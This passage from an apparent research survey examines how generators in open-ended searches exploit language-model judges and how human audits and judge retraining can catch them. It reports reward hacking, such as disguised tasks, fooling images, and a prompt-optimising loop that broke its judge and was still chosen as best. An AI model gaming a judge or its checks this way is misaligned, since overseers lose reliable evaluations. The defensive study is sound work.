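How much a search exploits flaws in embedding distance should depend on how it uses the distance. A search that keeps the most distant candidate selects strongly for distance. A fixed threshold selects for it less strongly, since distance beyond the threshold brings no benefit, but repeated attempts add some pressure. When Lange and colleagues evolved programs for solving competition maths problems, they allowed up to three novelty attempts. If each paraphrase of an archived item independently has a 10% chance of passing,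 the chance that at least one of three passes is about 27%.

QD-Rec does reward distance directly in one place, but there the generator can't inflate it. Before the generator writes anything, the system picks an item $c$ from its fixed pool by maximising

$$s(c)=\hat q(c)+\beta\Bigl(1-\max_{c'\in R}\mathrm{sim}(c,c')\Bigr),$$

where $\hat q(c)$ is a sampled estimate of quality, $R$ is the set of items already in the archive and $\beta=1$. The embeddings come from descriptions that existed before the search, so persuasive writing can't move them.

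The distance bonus is zero for an item already in the archive, so QD-Rec rarely picks the same item again. Ishida and colleagues report that none of its final archives contained any item twice. Yet they designed the system around the idea that one item can deserve several different recommendations. The bonus seems to have suppressed one of the kinds of variety the search was supposed to find.

### Distances over text, code and behaviour

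Text and code embeddings describe how an item is written. Designers can instead run the item and compare what it does.

| Distance over | Looks new but isn't | Looks old but isn't | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The same idea in different words | "Pull" in place of "push" | Before evaluation |
| Code | Renamed variables and reordered functions | One changed condition or sign | Before evaluation |
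| Measured behaviour | Random or broken behaviour | A difference that no test reveals | After evaluation |

The choice of embedding model matters too. Sakarvadia and colleagues used a model trained on code for programs and a general text model for everything else, including routes through 100 cities. Every valid route lists the same 100 cities, so a text model may give good and bad orders similar embeddings. This could be one reason the filter made results worse on that task.

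AC/DC uses behaviour to compare the language models it evolves. Each model has a "skill vector" with a 1 for every task it solved and a 0 for every task it failed. To choose which models survive, the system gives model $i$ the score

$$\tilde f_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in K_i}d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two skill vectors and $K_i$ contains the $k$ closest models among those that perform better than $i$. The best model has an infinite score. A weaker model survives if it is unlike the models that outperform it.

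Rewording its answers can't make a model more novel here, because novelty depends on which tasks it solves. But a broken model can still get a high novelty score. Suppose the best model solves 60 of 100 tasks, a second solves 57 of the same 60, and a third produces nonsense and solves none. If the distance between two models is the number of tasks on which they differ, and $k=1$, the second model scores 3 and the broken one scores 57. AC/DC removes broken models before this step with a "gibberish filter", in which a judge reads each model's answers to three random tasks.

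Random guessing causes a similar problem. On 100 yes-or-no tasks, the results of a model that guesses will differ from any fixed skill vector on about 50. A designer could detect this by testing the model twice, since a guesser's two sets of results would also differ on about 50 tasks.

Behaviour is harder to fake when it is measured by running the item on tests that the generator can neither choose nor see. A simulator records the same movement whether the task description mentions a box or a rescue. This advantage shrinks if the generator also writes the measurement. For example, two copies of an OMNI-EPIC task with different success checks could appear to behave differently. In AC/DC, a language model writes the tasks and their scoring functions, but the models under test are made by merging and altering the weights of existing models, and they cannot edit the tests.

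The same results could be used to measure a behavioural distance between tasks. If one task is a reworded copy of another, mostly the same models should pass both. AC/DC compares tasks by their text instead, which may work better when the population of models is small. Ten models can produce only 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, and many unrelated tasks would share the pattern in which every model passes.

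Stories and research ideas have no behaviour that a simulator can record. A language model can classify a story's genre or ending, but then the distance depends on a judge again, and the judge can make the same kind of mistake that put a text with no opinion among the positive film reviews.

### The price of a rejection

The calculation needs little compute. Each candidate requires one call to an embedding model, and comparing it with 1,000 archive entries of 512 numbers each takes about half a million multiplications. Running a judge on every candidate adds one call per candidate, or 1,000 in a typical QD-Rec run.

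Setting the threshold takes more work because typical similarity can vary with the task and the generator. In the unfiltered runs by Sakarvadia and colleagues, the average similarity between two candidates was about 0.98 for job-scheduling programs, 0.74 for circle-packing programs and 0.60 for prompts. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore reject many ordinary scheduling programs but catch little besides near-copies among prompts. On the route task, replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.7 Flash raised the average from about 0.91 to above 0.99.

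A sensible way to set the threshold is to collect pairs that people have labelled as duplicates or real variations and find the value that separates them best. If many duplicates lie further apart than the variations, as in the box example, the designer needs a judge or a different embedding. A lenient threshold seems a reasonable default. When Sakarvadia and colleagues filled a starting population with the best candidates from an earlier round, a limit of 0.98 sometimes beat having no limit because it removed near-copies. Stricter limits let in weaker candidates and gave worse results.

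Wrongly rejected variations are the hardest cost to estimate. Let $C$ be the evaluation cost saved by rejecting a duplicate, and $V$ the net value lost by rejecting a good variation, in the same units. If a share $u$ of rejections are real duplicates, the filter pays for itself, leaving aside its own small running cost, when

$$uC>(1-u)V,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u>\frac{V}{C+V}.$$

If a good variation is worth ten evaluations, at least 91% of rejections have to be correct for the filter to be worthwhile. In OMNI-EPIC, one evaluation means at least an hour of training, so $C$ is large and filtering first could save a lot of training time. For short texts, $C$ may be a single judge call, and losing one good stepping stone could outweigh many saved calls. A system that discards candidates before running them collects no data on $V$, so designers would have to run a random sample of the rejected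 candidates to find out how much value the filter loses.

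## Periodic human audits

The defences described so far all use one model or formula to check another. In a human audit, people periodically rate a sample of the archive, and the result determines whether the search continues. People also make mistakes, but there is less reason to expect them to make the ones that language models share, so an audit can reveal errors that a larger panel of models would repeat.

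Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, found what looks like one of these shared errors. They had 63 people and 12 language models rate how interesting and how difficult various maths problems were. The squared correlation between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47. For the reasoning models it was about 0.9 or higher, and only two of the 12 models fell below 0.8. Noise in individual people's ratings probably explains part of the gap. Still, a search guided by a panel of these models might well drift towards problems that are merely hard, because the models would all rate them as interesting.

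### The QDAIF study

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF) reports the most relevant audit. In the main experiments, a language model answered two questions about each new text. The first was whether the text was a good piece on the set topic, such as a story about a spy and a politician. The quality score, from 0 to 1, was based on how probable the model found "yes" compared with "no". The second was about the kind of text, such as whether the story was closer to romance or horror, and the answer's probability determined which of the archive's 20 cells the text went into. Each run repeated this process 2,000 times.

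Six people, all co-authors or their colleagues, then rated texts from 28 experiments, which included simpler methods as well as versions of QDAIF. The researchers took five texts from each experiment, spread across the cells, and two people rated each text, for a total of 280 ratings of 140 texts. The raters saw only the text and the instructions. They scored each text from one to five for quality and assigned it to a category, such as romance, horror or neither.

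For QDAIF's texts, the judge agreed with the human raters on a text's category 83.3% of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. These figures don't measure agreement on quality. They come from about 15 texts, so they amount to roughly 25 matches out of 30 and 12 out of 15. Across the whole study, judge-rater and rater-rater agreement were both 73%.

The two raters' quality scores differed by 0.9 points on average. Their ratings led the researchers to suspect that QDAIF had exploited its judge, because the judge's scores stopped tracking the human ones between 0.995 and 1. The evidence for this is limited. The researchers grouped the texts into score ranges of similar size, so the top range held only part of the 140 texts. Some loss of correlation is also expected in such a narrow band, since scores of 0.996 and 0.999 hardly distinguish two texts. But these small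 differences decide which text keeps its cell, so once the texts in a cell score above 0.995, further replacements may not improve quality as people see it.

The human ratings also nearly erased QDAIF's lead over a method that sampled texts from a fixed prompt without any search. On a measure that combines quality and variety, QDAIF was clearly ahead by the judge's scores, but the two methods were almost level by the human ratings (0.772 against 0.767). The fixed prompt's texts also had the higher average human quality rating (4.1 points against 3.9). With 15 texts per method, neither of these differences in the human ratings means much.

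Even small samples can catch a gross failure. The researchers compared four versions of QDAIF with matching searches guided by embedding similarity, which rewarded near-copies of a query. Human raters scored QDAIF's texts higher in all four pairs, with averages of 1.7 to 4.3 points against 1.3 to 2.3 for the embedding-guided texts, though each average came from only five texts.

### What OMNI-EPIC's participants checked

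The user study by Faldor and colleagues had more raters, but its 50 participants judged only whether the robot had succeeded at each task. They agreed with the success detector 72.7% of the time. Nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting, so the study provides no evidence about the interestingness judge.

The 72.7% agreement between participants and the success detector isn't strong evidence that the detector works. In the run that Faldor and colleagues illustrate, the detector passed 16 of the 22 tasks that agents attempted, which is also 72.7%. If the videos had the same mix of passes and failures, a participant who answered "yes" every time would have agreed with the detector just as often.

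The same problem affects any audit in which most items pass. In *IDEA2* (2026), four experts checked questions for a knowledge-modelling project. They agreed 89.8% of the time, but 93.4% of their ratings were acceptances, and raters who accepted that share at random would agree about 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.177. An audit of an archive should therefore report agreement corrected for chance, or include enough known failures that an auditor who approves everything scores badly.

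### How many items, and which ones

Suppose 1% of a large archive consists of exploits. A random sample of 100 items misses all of them with probability

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

If 300 randomly chosen items are all clean, the designers can be 95% confident that the rate of exploits is below about 1%, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. Ruling out a rate of $p$ at this confidence level takes about $3/p$ clean items. In a small archive, people can read everything.

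This assumes that raters recognise every exploit they see. If they recognise only half and 1% of items are exploits, they will find none in a sample of 100 with probability 0.61. Finding none in 300 items only bounds the exploit rate at about 2%. Raters also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 5% of good items, a sample of 100 produces about five false alarms and, on average, at most one real exploit, so somebody should check each flagged item again before deleting it.

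Random sampling is inefficient when exploits are rare, and designers usually have some idea where to look. The obvious place is among the highest scores, because selection favours items that the judge has overrated and QDAIF's scores were least informative there. If an archive of 1,000 items contained ten exploits, eight of them among the 50 highest scores, reading those 50 items would find all eight. A random sample of 50 would contain 0.5 exploits on average, and none with probability 0.60. If the judge only answers yes or no, items can be ranked by the probability it assigns to "yes".

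| Sample | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Gives the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Common exploits of any kind, including ones nobody expected | Rare exploits | Yes |
| Highest scores | Exploits that win by a wide margin | Exploits that barely pass | No |
| Highest disagreement between judges | Exploits that work on some of the judges | Exploits that work on all of them | No |

In the example, 16% of the top 50 are exploits, compared with 1% of the archive. Anyone who mistook the first figure for the second would abandon a fairly healthy search. Auditors could also make the opposite mistake, because the top-scoring tasks can all be sound even when a worthless task barely passes the judge and then serves as a parent. Of the three samples, only the random one doesn't depend on the designers' guess about where the exploits are.

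The samples can be combined if each group is weighted by its share of the archive,

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,$$

where $W_h$ is the share of items in group $h$ and $\hat p_h$ is the exploit rate found there. Suppose people read the top 50 and find eight exploits, then read 100 random items from the other 950 and find none. The estimate is $0.05\times16\%=0.8\%$. The 95% upper limit for the second group is about 3%, so the rate for the whole archive could still be as high as 3.6%.

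*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) used this method on research ideas written by language models. Annotators checked 60 ideas, including 25 that the researchers picked at random and 20 that automatic checks had flagged as not new. The annotators confirmed 28 of these 45 as novel, which gave a weighted estimate that 60% of the full set of 400 ideas were novel.

The annotators' labels also showed that some automatic novelty checks were useless. One rejected 27 of the 28 confirmed ideas and all 17 that the annotators judged already done, while two others rejected nothing in either group. Sampling only accepted items would miss ideas that were wrongly rejected, so an audit of a search should include some candidates that the judge turned down.

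### When to audit and when to stop

How often to audit depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Suppose an exploit accounts for 0.5% of the archive at the first audit and doubles its share by each later one, reaching 4% at the fourth. If each audit samples 50 random items, the chance of having found the exploit is 53% by the second audit and 98% by the fourth. A single audit of 200 items at the end would almost certainly find it too, but the exploit could have influenced other candidates throughout the run. For the same number of ratings, frequent small audits limit the damage better, though each one is more likely to miss an exploit than a large audit at the same point would be.

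The team should choose its stopping rule before the search begins, because people who have watched scores rise for a week will be tempted to explain away a bad result. One possible rule is to pause the search when a random sample of 100 contains at least three confirmed exploits. This rule would pause a search with a 5% exploit rate 88% of the time and one with a 1% rate 8% of the time. But over ten audits, the search with the 1% rate would have a 56% chance of being paused at least once, so a long run needs a higher threshold or a second sample before the team takes drastic action.

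A rule could also compare trends, using the average human score in place of a held-out judge's scores. Such a comparison can justify a pause even if nobody can identify an exploit in any single item.

After a pause, the team can restore the archive from the last clean audit, or delete the exploits and everything descended from them. The second option preserves more work but requires a record of which items the generator read when it wrote each new one. Either option may leave some exploits in the archive, because a sample of 100 items often misses exploits that occur at a rate of 1%.

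Raters shouldn't know an item's score, its age or whether the judge accepted it. Including a few items from earlier audits helps distinguish a change in the archive from a change in the raters. To judge novelty, raters also need to see what already exists. The annotators for *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* compared each idea with 20 abstracts, and auditors could likewise compare each archive item with its nearest neighbours. Once the team has used ratings to retrain the judge, it needs new ratings to measure the result.

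### How far to trust the ratings

Experts often disagree about research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews of ideas from people and from a language model. Agreement between reviewers was 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% for papers submitted to two major conferences. According to *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), two experts who rated the same idea's novelty on a ten-point scale were within one point of each other only 49.1% of the time.

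*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) split each idea's reviewers into two halves, whose novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.262. Adjusting for the full number of reviewers gives a reliability of 0.415. Even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.415}\approx0.64$ with the average human rating, so a low correlation in an audit doesn't prove that the judge is bad. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability to 0.8 would take nearly six times as many reviewers, or about 17 for an idea that had three.

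People agree more on some other judgments. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, average interest ratings from two halves of the participants had a squared correlation of 0.72. But around 30 people rated most of the problems, and the set ranged from competition questions to "What is 28 + 13?", both of which make agreement easier. Two experts in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) agreed on which of two proposals was more original in 13 of 15 cases (95% interval about 60% to 98%).

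Noisy ratings can still support firm conclusions about large groups of items. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons of research ideas from 105 computer scientists and used them to rank 24 language models and research agents. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on novelty only 54.4% of the time. Yet rankings recomputed from a random half of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. An audit is therefore much more reliable for comparing this month's archive with last month's than for rejecting a single item, provided it collects enough ratings. With the spread of scores seen in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ten independent ratings would estimate a group's average only to within about 1.3 points out of ten.

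Adding raters won't remove a bias they all share, and experts seem to share a bias toward ideas that read well. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out an idea from the earlier study, assigned at random within a topic they preferred. A language model had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects blind. The table gives average scores out of ten before and after the ideas were carried out.

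| Source of the idea | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 5.8 → 4.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 5.4 → 3.4 |
| People | 4.9 → 4.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 4.8 → 4.8 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

The language model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four measures. They lost their lead, and the human ideas' remaining advantage was not significant. Reviewers of finished projects looked harder at results and experimental design in both groups, so a stricter standard alone doesn't explain why the language model's ideas fell so much further. Changes made during execution don't explain it either, because the researchers altered only experimental details, about three per project in both groups.

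One of the language model's ideas was praised for including a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out had to replace the speakers with an automatic judge, and a reviewer then marked the project down for this. Human evaluations planned for five other ideas from the model were also replaced with automatic ones, but excluding all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

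This result probably carries over to open-ended search, because the language model's ideas had also been through a selection step. The system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest with a model that was not trained on human ratings of those ideas. Blinded experts then overrated the selected ideas. Within each group, scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated, from −0.32 to 0.21. But with so few ideas and such noisy ratings, a weak correlation would be likely even if the first reviews had some predictive value.

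Auditors should judge what an item does, rather than how it is described, wherever they can. Someone reading a description of OMNI-EPIC's domino task would expect a chain reaction, but a video would show whether nine dominoes were still standing. For stories and ideas that nobody can run, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends rewriting all items in a uniform style, which limits the effect of polished writing but not of appealing claims.

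### Time and pay

The cost of an audit depends almost entirely on what the raters have to do. The last column assumes 100 items with two ratings each.

| Task | Time per rating | Pay per rating | Pay for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a robot's success from a video (OMNI-EPIC) | Under 1 minute | $0.25 | $50 |
| Reviewing a research idea | 32 minutes | $25 | $5,000 |
| Reviewing a finished research project | 52.5 minutes | $50 | $10,000 |

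Carrying out the ideas cost far more than reviewing them. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and carrying out an idea took 103 hours on average, so each idea cost about $2,660, or $266,000 for 100, before computing costs. Even reviewing the ideas alone would cost many times more than some of the searches the reviews might be used to check, since a run of QD-Rec, the recommendation search, cost between $13 and $62.

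Finding the raters may be harder than paying them. Reviewers in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* wrote 3.8 reviews each on average, so 200 ratings at that workload would take more than 50 experts. Giving each expert more items risks careless ratings. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* calls its labelling "extremely strenuous", and it had one annotator per item. Rather than rely on that description, a team can measure fatigue by placing known duplicates early and late in a session and checking whether raters miss more of the late ones.

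## Retraining the judge on exploits it missed

When an audit finds an exploit, deleting the bad items doesn't stop the generator from producing more or the judge from accepting them. The obvious next step is to change the judge. The OMNI and QDAIF papers both suggested using human ratings to do this, but nobody seems to have tested the idea on an interestingness judge in an open-ended search. The closest experiment dates from 2014, when researchers ran an evolutionary search against image classifiers. Most of the newer evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

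### One round of repair

Suppose the exploit is a box-pushing task that gets into the archive because its description mentions rescue missions. One round of repair then has six steps.

1. An audit, or a gap between the judge's scores and a held-out judge's, leads the team to the task.

2. Someone labels it, which takes more thought than marking it as bad. The fault is that the archive already holds a task about pushing boxes. The rescue language is only how the task got past the judge.

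3. The team changes the judge. It can fine-tune the judge on labelled items, show it a few of them in its prompt, or add an instruction to ignore the story around a task. Fine-tuning needs the most labels. Examples and instructions take effect at once, but the judge may give them little weight.

4. The new judge rates a test set. This should contain old exploits, further exploits of the same kind that the team kept out of the training data, and good items that the judge must go on accepting.

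5. The new version replaces the old one, and the system records which version scored each item.

6. The new judge re-scores the archive. In QDAIF, for example, if the old judge gave an exploit 0.999, a good story that gets 0.95 from the new judge can't replace it until the new judge has scored the exploit as well. Items built on the exploit need new scores too.

Fixing one exploit rarely ends the problem. Suppose three tricks add 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 points to a candidate's score. While all three work, candidates with the first trick win, and the others hardly appear among the accepted items. Once the team removes the first trick, candidates with the second win, and the largest possible overrating has dropped by only half a point. The search doesn't need to discover anything new for this to happen, because it was already producing candidates with the second trick.

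### Evolved images and retrained classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high confidence scores from two classifiers. One was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The search kept an archive with one place per class, much like QDAIF's grid. At each step it mutated a random image from the archive, and the new image replaced the stored one in every class where it scored higher.

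In the retraining experiments, a small network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Within 200 generations, the digit classifier gave the evolved images a median confidence of 99.99%, although they did not look like digits to people. The photograph classifier's median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, close to its median of 86.7% for real photographs it classified correctly.

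The researchers then added a new class of evolved fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and evolved more images against that network. For digits, they repeated this until they had 15 networks, each trained on images evolved against all the earlier ones.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained networks | 14 | 1 |
| Training images in an ordinary class | about 6,000 | about 1,300 |
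| Training images in the fooling class, last network | 19,000 | 9,000 |
| Median confidence in newly evolved images, first → last network | 99.99% → 99.15% | 88.1% → 11.7% |
| Error on ordinary images, first → last network | 0.94% → 0.95% | 42.6% → 42.6% |

Retraining did not protect the digit classifier. The median dipped to 73% and 76% in two of the rounds and was above 97% in all the others. Yet each new network had learned to classify the older evolved images correctly. The last one made about 97 errors on a test set of 12,300 images, about 95 of them on the 10,000 real digits and roughly two on the 2,300 older evolved images. It would have passed almost any regression test built from past exploits, but the next run of evolution still fooled it.

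The photograph classifier became much harder to fool after one round of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Photographs have textures and lighting that the patterns lack, while a digit is only a few strokes on a plain background. The new class of fooling images was about seven times as large as an ordinary class, and retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. In the digit experiment, over-weighting the fooling images made no difference.

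They also suggest why new fooling images are so easy to find. A classifier learns only the borders between its classes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the region assigned to a class can be vastly larger than the part that real examples occupy, and the network can be very confident far from the border, even where there are no real examples. Each retraining moves some borders but leaves most of the space unexplored. A language model that answers "interesting" or "not interesting" also draws a border, but its training is so much broader that the comparison is loose.

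It isn't clear how long the improvement on photographs would have lasted, because the researchers retrained that network only once. They also ran the second search with the same drawing method as the first, so the fall to 11.7% is weak evidence about other kinds of image.

### Rejecting a style instead of a fault

Picbreeder is a website where people breed images by choosing the ones they like as parents for the next generation, then name the results. It uses the same drawing method as the retraining experiments. The original photograph classifier often gave these images a label related to the breeder's name for them. Nguyen and colleagues ran the retrained classifier on 70 of these images, and it put 45 in the class of generated images.

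They count these 45 as correct, because the drawing method had produced them, and conclude that the network had learned features common to all images made this way. The same result would be alarming in an interestingness judge, because the repaired judge would have thrown out 64% of the images that people had selected as worth keeping.

The labels probably caused this. The fooling class was a random sample of evolved images, half from the first generation of each run and half from the last, and nobody checked which of them had a fault. Some evolved images resemble the object the classifier named. The dependable difference between the new class and the others was the style of drawing, so the network learned that. The fall in confidence to 11.7% could come from a network that spots fakes or from one that rejects everything drawn in this style.

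A selection of the fooling images also won an award at a juried student art exhibition, which gave awards to 21% of submissions. The images apparently work as abstract art, even though they fail as pictures of starfish or baseballs. Whether an item is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted, and labeling it only "bad" loses that information.

A judge of tasks or stories could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 20% of proposed tasks mention a rescue, and a quarter of those are old tasks in disguise. If all the rejected examples in the training data mention rescues and none of the accepted ones do, the judge can fit the data perfectly by rejecting every task that mentions one. It would block the disguised tasks, which are 5% of all proposals, along with good tasks that make up another 15%. A test set of old exploits and ordinary good tasks wouldn't reveal the loss.

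The remedy is to add examples to the data so that style no longer predicts fault. For each exploit, the team can add the same weak task in plain words, labelled "reject", and a new, worthwhile rescue task, labelled "accept". The test set needs such pairs too. None of the experiments described here measured how well this works for an interestingness judge, but it addresses the most likely cause of the Picbreeder result.

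### Which weakness to repair first

An audit may find several weaknesses at once, and a team with few labels has to choose. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way of predicting which one a generator will exploit first. If the generator produces a kind of bad answer with frequency $p$, and the judge accepts it with false-positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$, then the weakness has an *exposure* of

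$$r = p\times \mathrm{FPR}.$$

Multiplied by the number of candidates, this is the expected number of bad ones that get through.

They tested the idea by training a small language model, the generator, on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematics but that some judges accepted anyway. The untrained generator almost never wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760), so they first fine-tuned it to produce each kind at a chosen rate. The generator then began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first weakness it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of these runs, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest frequency in two.

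Four further runs were a small test of what happens after a repair, with a fixed rule blocking one weakness in each. The researchers recorded their predictions first. Predictions of the next exploit based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate alone were wrong in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the weakness with the highest false-positive rate, and the generator still exploited the same weakness as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the weakness that the generator had originally exploited. The generator then exploited a different one, and the repair delayed the first exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in runs of 300.

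Here is how exposure might rank repairs for an interestingness judge. The numbers are invented.

| Weakness | Candidates that have it, per 1,000 | Share of them that the judge accepts | Exposure, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial task in grand language | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Old task in new words | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Success check that anything passes | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

If a repair cuts the acceptance rate to a fifth, fixing the judge's weakness to grand language would prevent 24 bad acceptances per 1,000 candidates, while fixing the broken success check would prevent fewer than four. Testing only the judge would make the broken check look like the worst problem, because the judge misses it nine times out of ten. After the grand-language repair, reworded tasks would have the highest exposure and should come next.

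Exposure measures how many false positives the judge accepts, not how much harm each one does, so a team should also consider the harm of a typical false positive. It also has to keep measuring the frequencies. If one task with a broken check enters the archive and the generator starts to copy it, the number of such tasks per 1,000 could rise from 5 to 50, and the exposure from 4.5 to 45. Similarly, in six runs of the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the second had the higher false-positive rate.

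The formula's one wrong prediction shows that it leaves out how often the judge accepts ordinary answers. The judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the generator's answers overall, so the exploit was hardly more likely to succeed than an ordinary attempt. This also helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers were seldom rewarded. A similar effect occurs in a search that only accepts or rejects candidates. Suppose 2% of candidates contain an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time. Exploits make up about 2% of the accepted items if half of the honest candidates pass, but 38% if only 2% of the honest candidates pass.

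In *SimHack* (2026), a generator that exploited its reward more often before training sometimes took much longer to do so in most of its outputs. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts also affected the timing for the same generator. Exposure is therefore better for predicting which weakness will be exploited next in one system than for judging which of two systems is safer. The predictions by Lyu and colleagues also cover only weaknesses they already knew about, in one small model they had deliberately primed.

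### Six rounds of rewriting a judge's instructions

Most interestingness judges are prompted models, so the easiest way to fix one is to change its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes trying this on a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. The judge was too lenient. For example, it gave a robustness score of 4 to a program that would eventually have run out of memory and crashed, while a human expert gave it 1. An automatic loop compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories, analysed the mismatches and revised the prompt.

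| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement, of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting prompt) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
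| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rounds 3 and 5 are the closest to retraining on missed exploits, since each added a rule about a fault that the judge had overlooked. Neither improved overall agreement by more than one directory. The rules may still have worked on the faults they targeted, because a judge could start catching memory leaks without agreeing more often on the other directories. But these few corrections did not make the judge stricter in general.

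Wahi attributes the gain in round 6 to structure, because a judge that has to write its reasons before its score can base the score on them instead of justifying it afterwards. The explanation is plausible and the change takes almost no effort to try, but the evidence is thin. The gain is five directories over round 5 and three over the starting prompt, from one run of each.

Wahi also reports that the tuned prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning but 51.9% on the full set, which includes those 15. If the judge matched 12 of the 15 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, which is probably part of the reason. But senior engineers rated the 15 tuning directories, while a language model that Wahi had calibrated against those ratings labelled the other 39. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors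 in the model's labels. Either way, a team that tests a repaired judge only on the items used to repair it will overestimate its accuracy.

Wahi's conclusion from this and other failures was that a language model's approval should never be final. In the system's main loop, one model proposes changes to a prompt, another reviews them, and fixed rules can overrule the reviewer:

- A limit on edits and added examples keeps each revision small.
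- A scan rejects revisions that tell the model to read files or run commands.
- A trial run checks that the revised prompt still works and that its promised output format hasn't changed.
- The model that writes the revisions never sees a frozen set of test cases, and the system reads only the overall pass rate from it.
- A few planted cases have reference answers that no honest analysis would produce, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

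After a revision, the system also runs the training cases again and undoes the change if the pass rate has dropped.

Two incidents show why a team that retrains a judge might want such rules. An early version of the loop replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The broken judge returned no scores, so the software filled in a 3 each time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because most human scores were close to 3. The loop chose this prompt as the best, and only a human audit caught the problem. In another case, a software bug reversed some human labels on contracts, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match the reversed labels. A wrongly labelled exploit could damage an interestingness judge in the same way.

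In about 50 revision cycles, the rules and the repeat test rejected or undid 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of those, which then made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi did not run the same loop without these safeguards, so their overall benefit is unknown. Rules like these can confirm that a repaired judge still returns valid verdicts and rejects planted junk, but they can't test whether it recognises an interesting idea.

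### Updating a measure during the search

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that updates its measure of difference between items as it runs, but not its quality score. The difference measure decides where each item belongs in the archive.

An evaluator sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The system places each item at a point $z$ on a two-dimensional map and adjusts the map to reduce

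$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is distance and item 2 is the one that the evaluator found more similar to item 1. The loss is zero once item 3 is further away than item 2 by at least the margin $m$.

The first comparisons use random items, which look little like what the search finds later. The system therefore updates the map at the start and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, each time with comparisons of items from the current archive. It then places the existing items in a new archive according to their positions on the new map.

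The researchers compared this with a version that made all its comparisons on random items before the search began. On a robot-arm task, the updated version scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and variety of everything it found, compared with 54.5 for the version that learned once and 74.8 for a search that used the true measure. On a maze task, the scores were 42.0, 35.6 and 42.7. The updated version and the one that learned once used the same number of comparisons, so the benefit came from their timing. The benefit was less consistent for the items still in the archive at the end. There, the updated version scored 56.4 against 31.8 on the arm task, but 22.5 against 23.7 on the maze task.

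Retraining worked with a modest number of labels, even when some were wrong. The arm task used 1,000 labeled comparisons and the maze used 200. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels on the arm task, the retrained judge still beat the one trained only once on perfect labels.

This is the best evidence that a search can keep working when its measure is replaced partway through, but it isn't evidence about exploits. The "human" answers in both robot tasks came from a formula that used the true positions, and those in a later test with images came from a model trained on human judgments. Nothing in the search was optimized to fool the evaluator. The last update also comes at the halfway point, so the measure would not change in response to an exploit that emerged later.

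### Training the judge and the generator together

If periodic repairs always leave the judge behind the newest exploits, updating it continuously might help. Several research groups have done this in reinforcement learning. People can't write labels fast enough for a judge that changes every few steps, so the methods differ mainly in where the labels come from.

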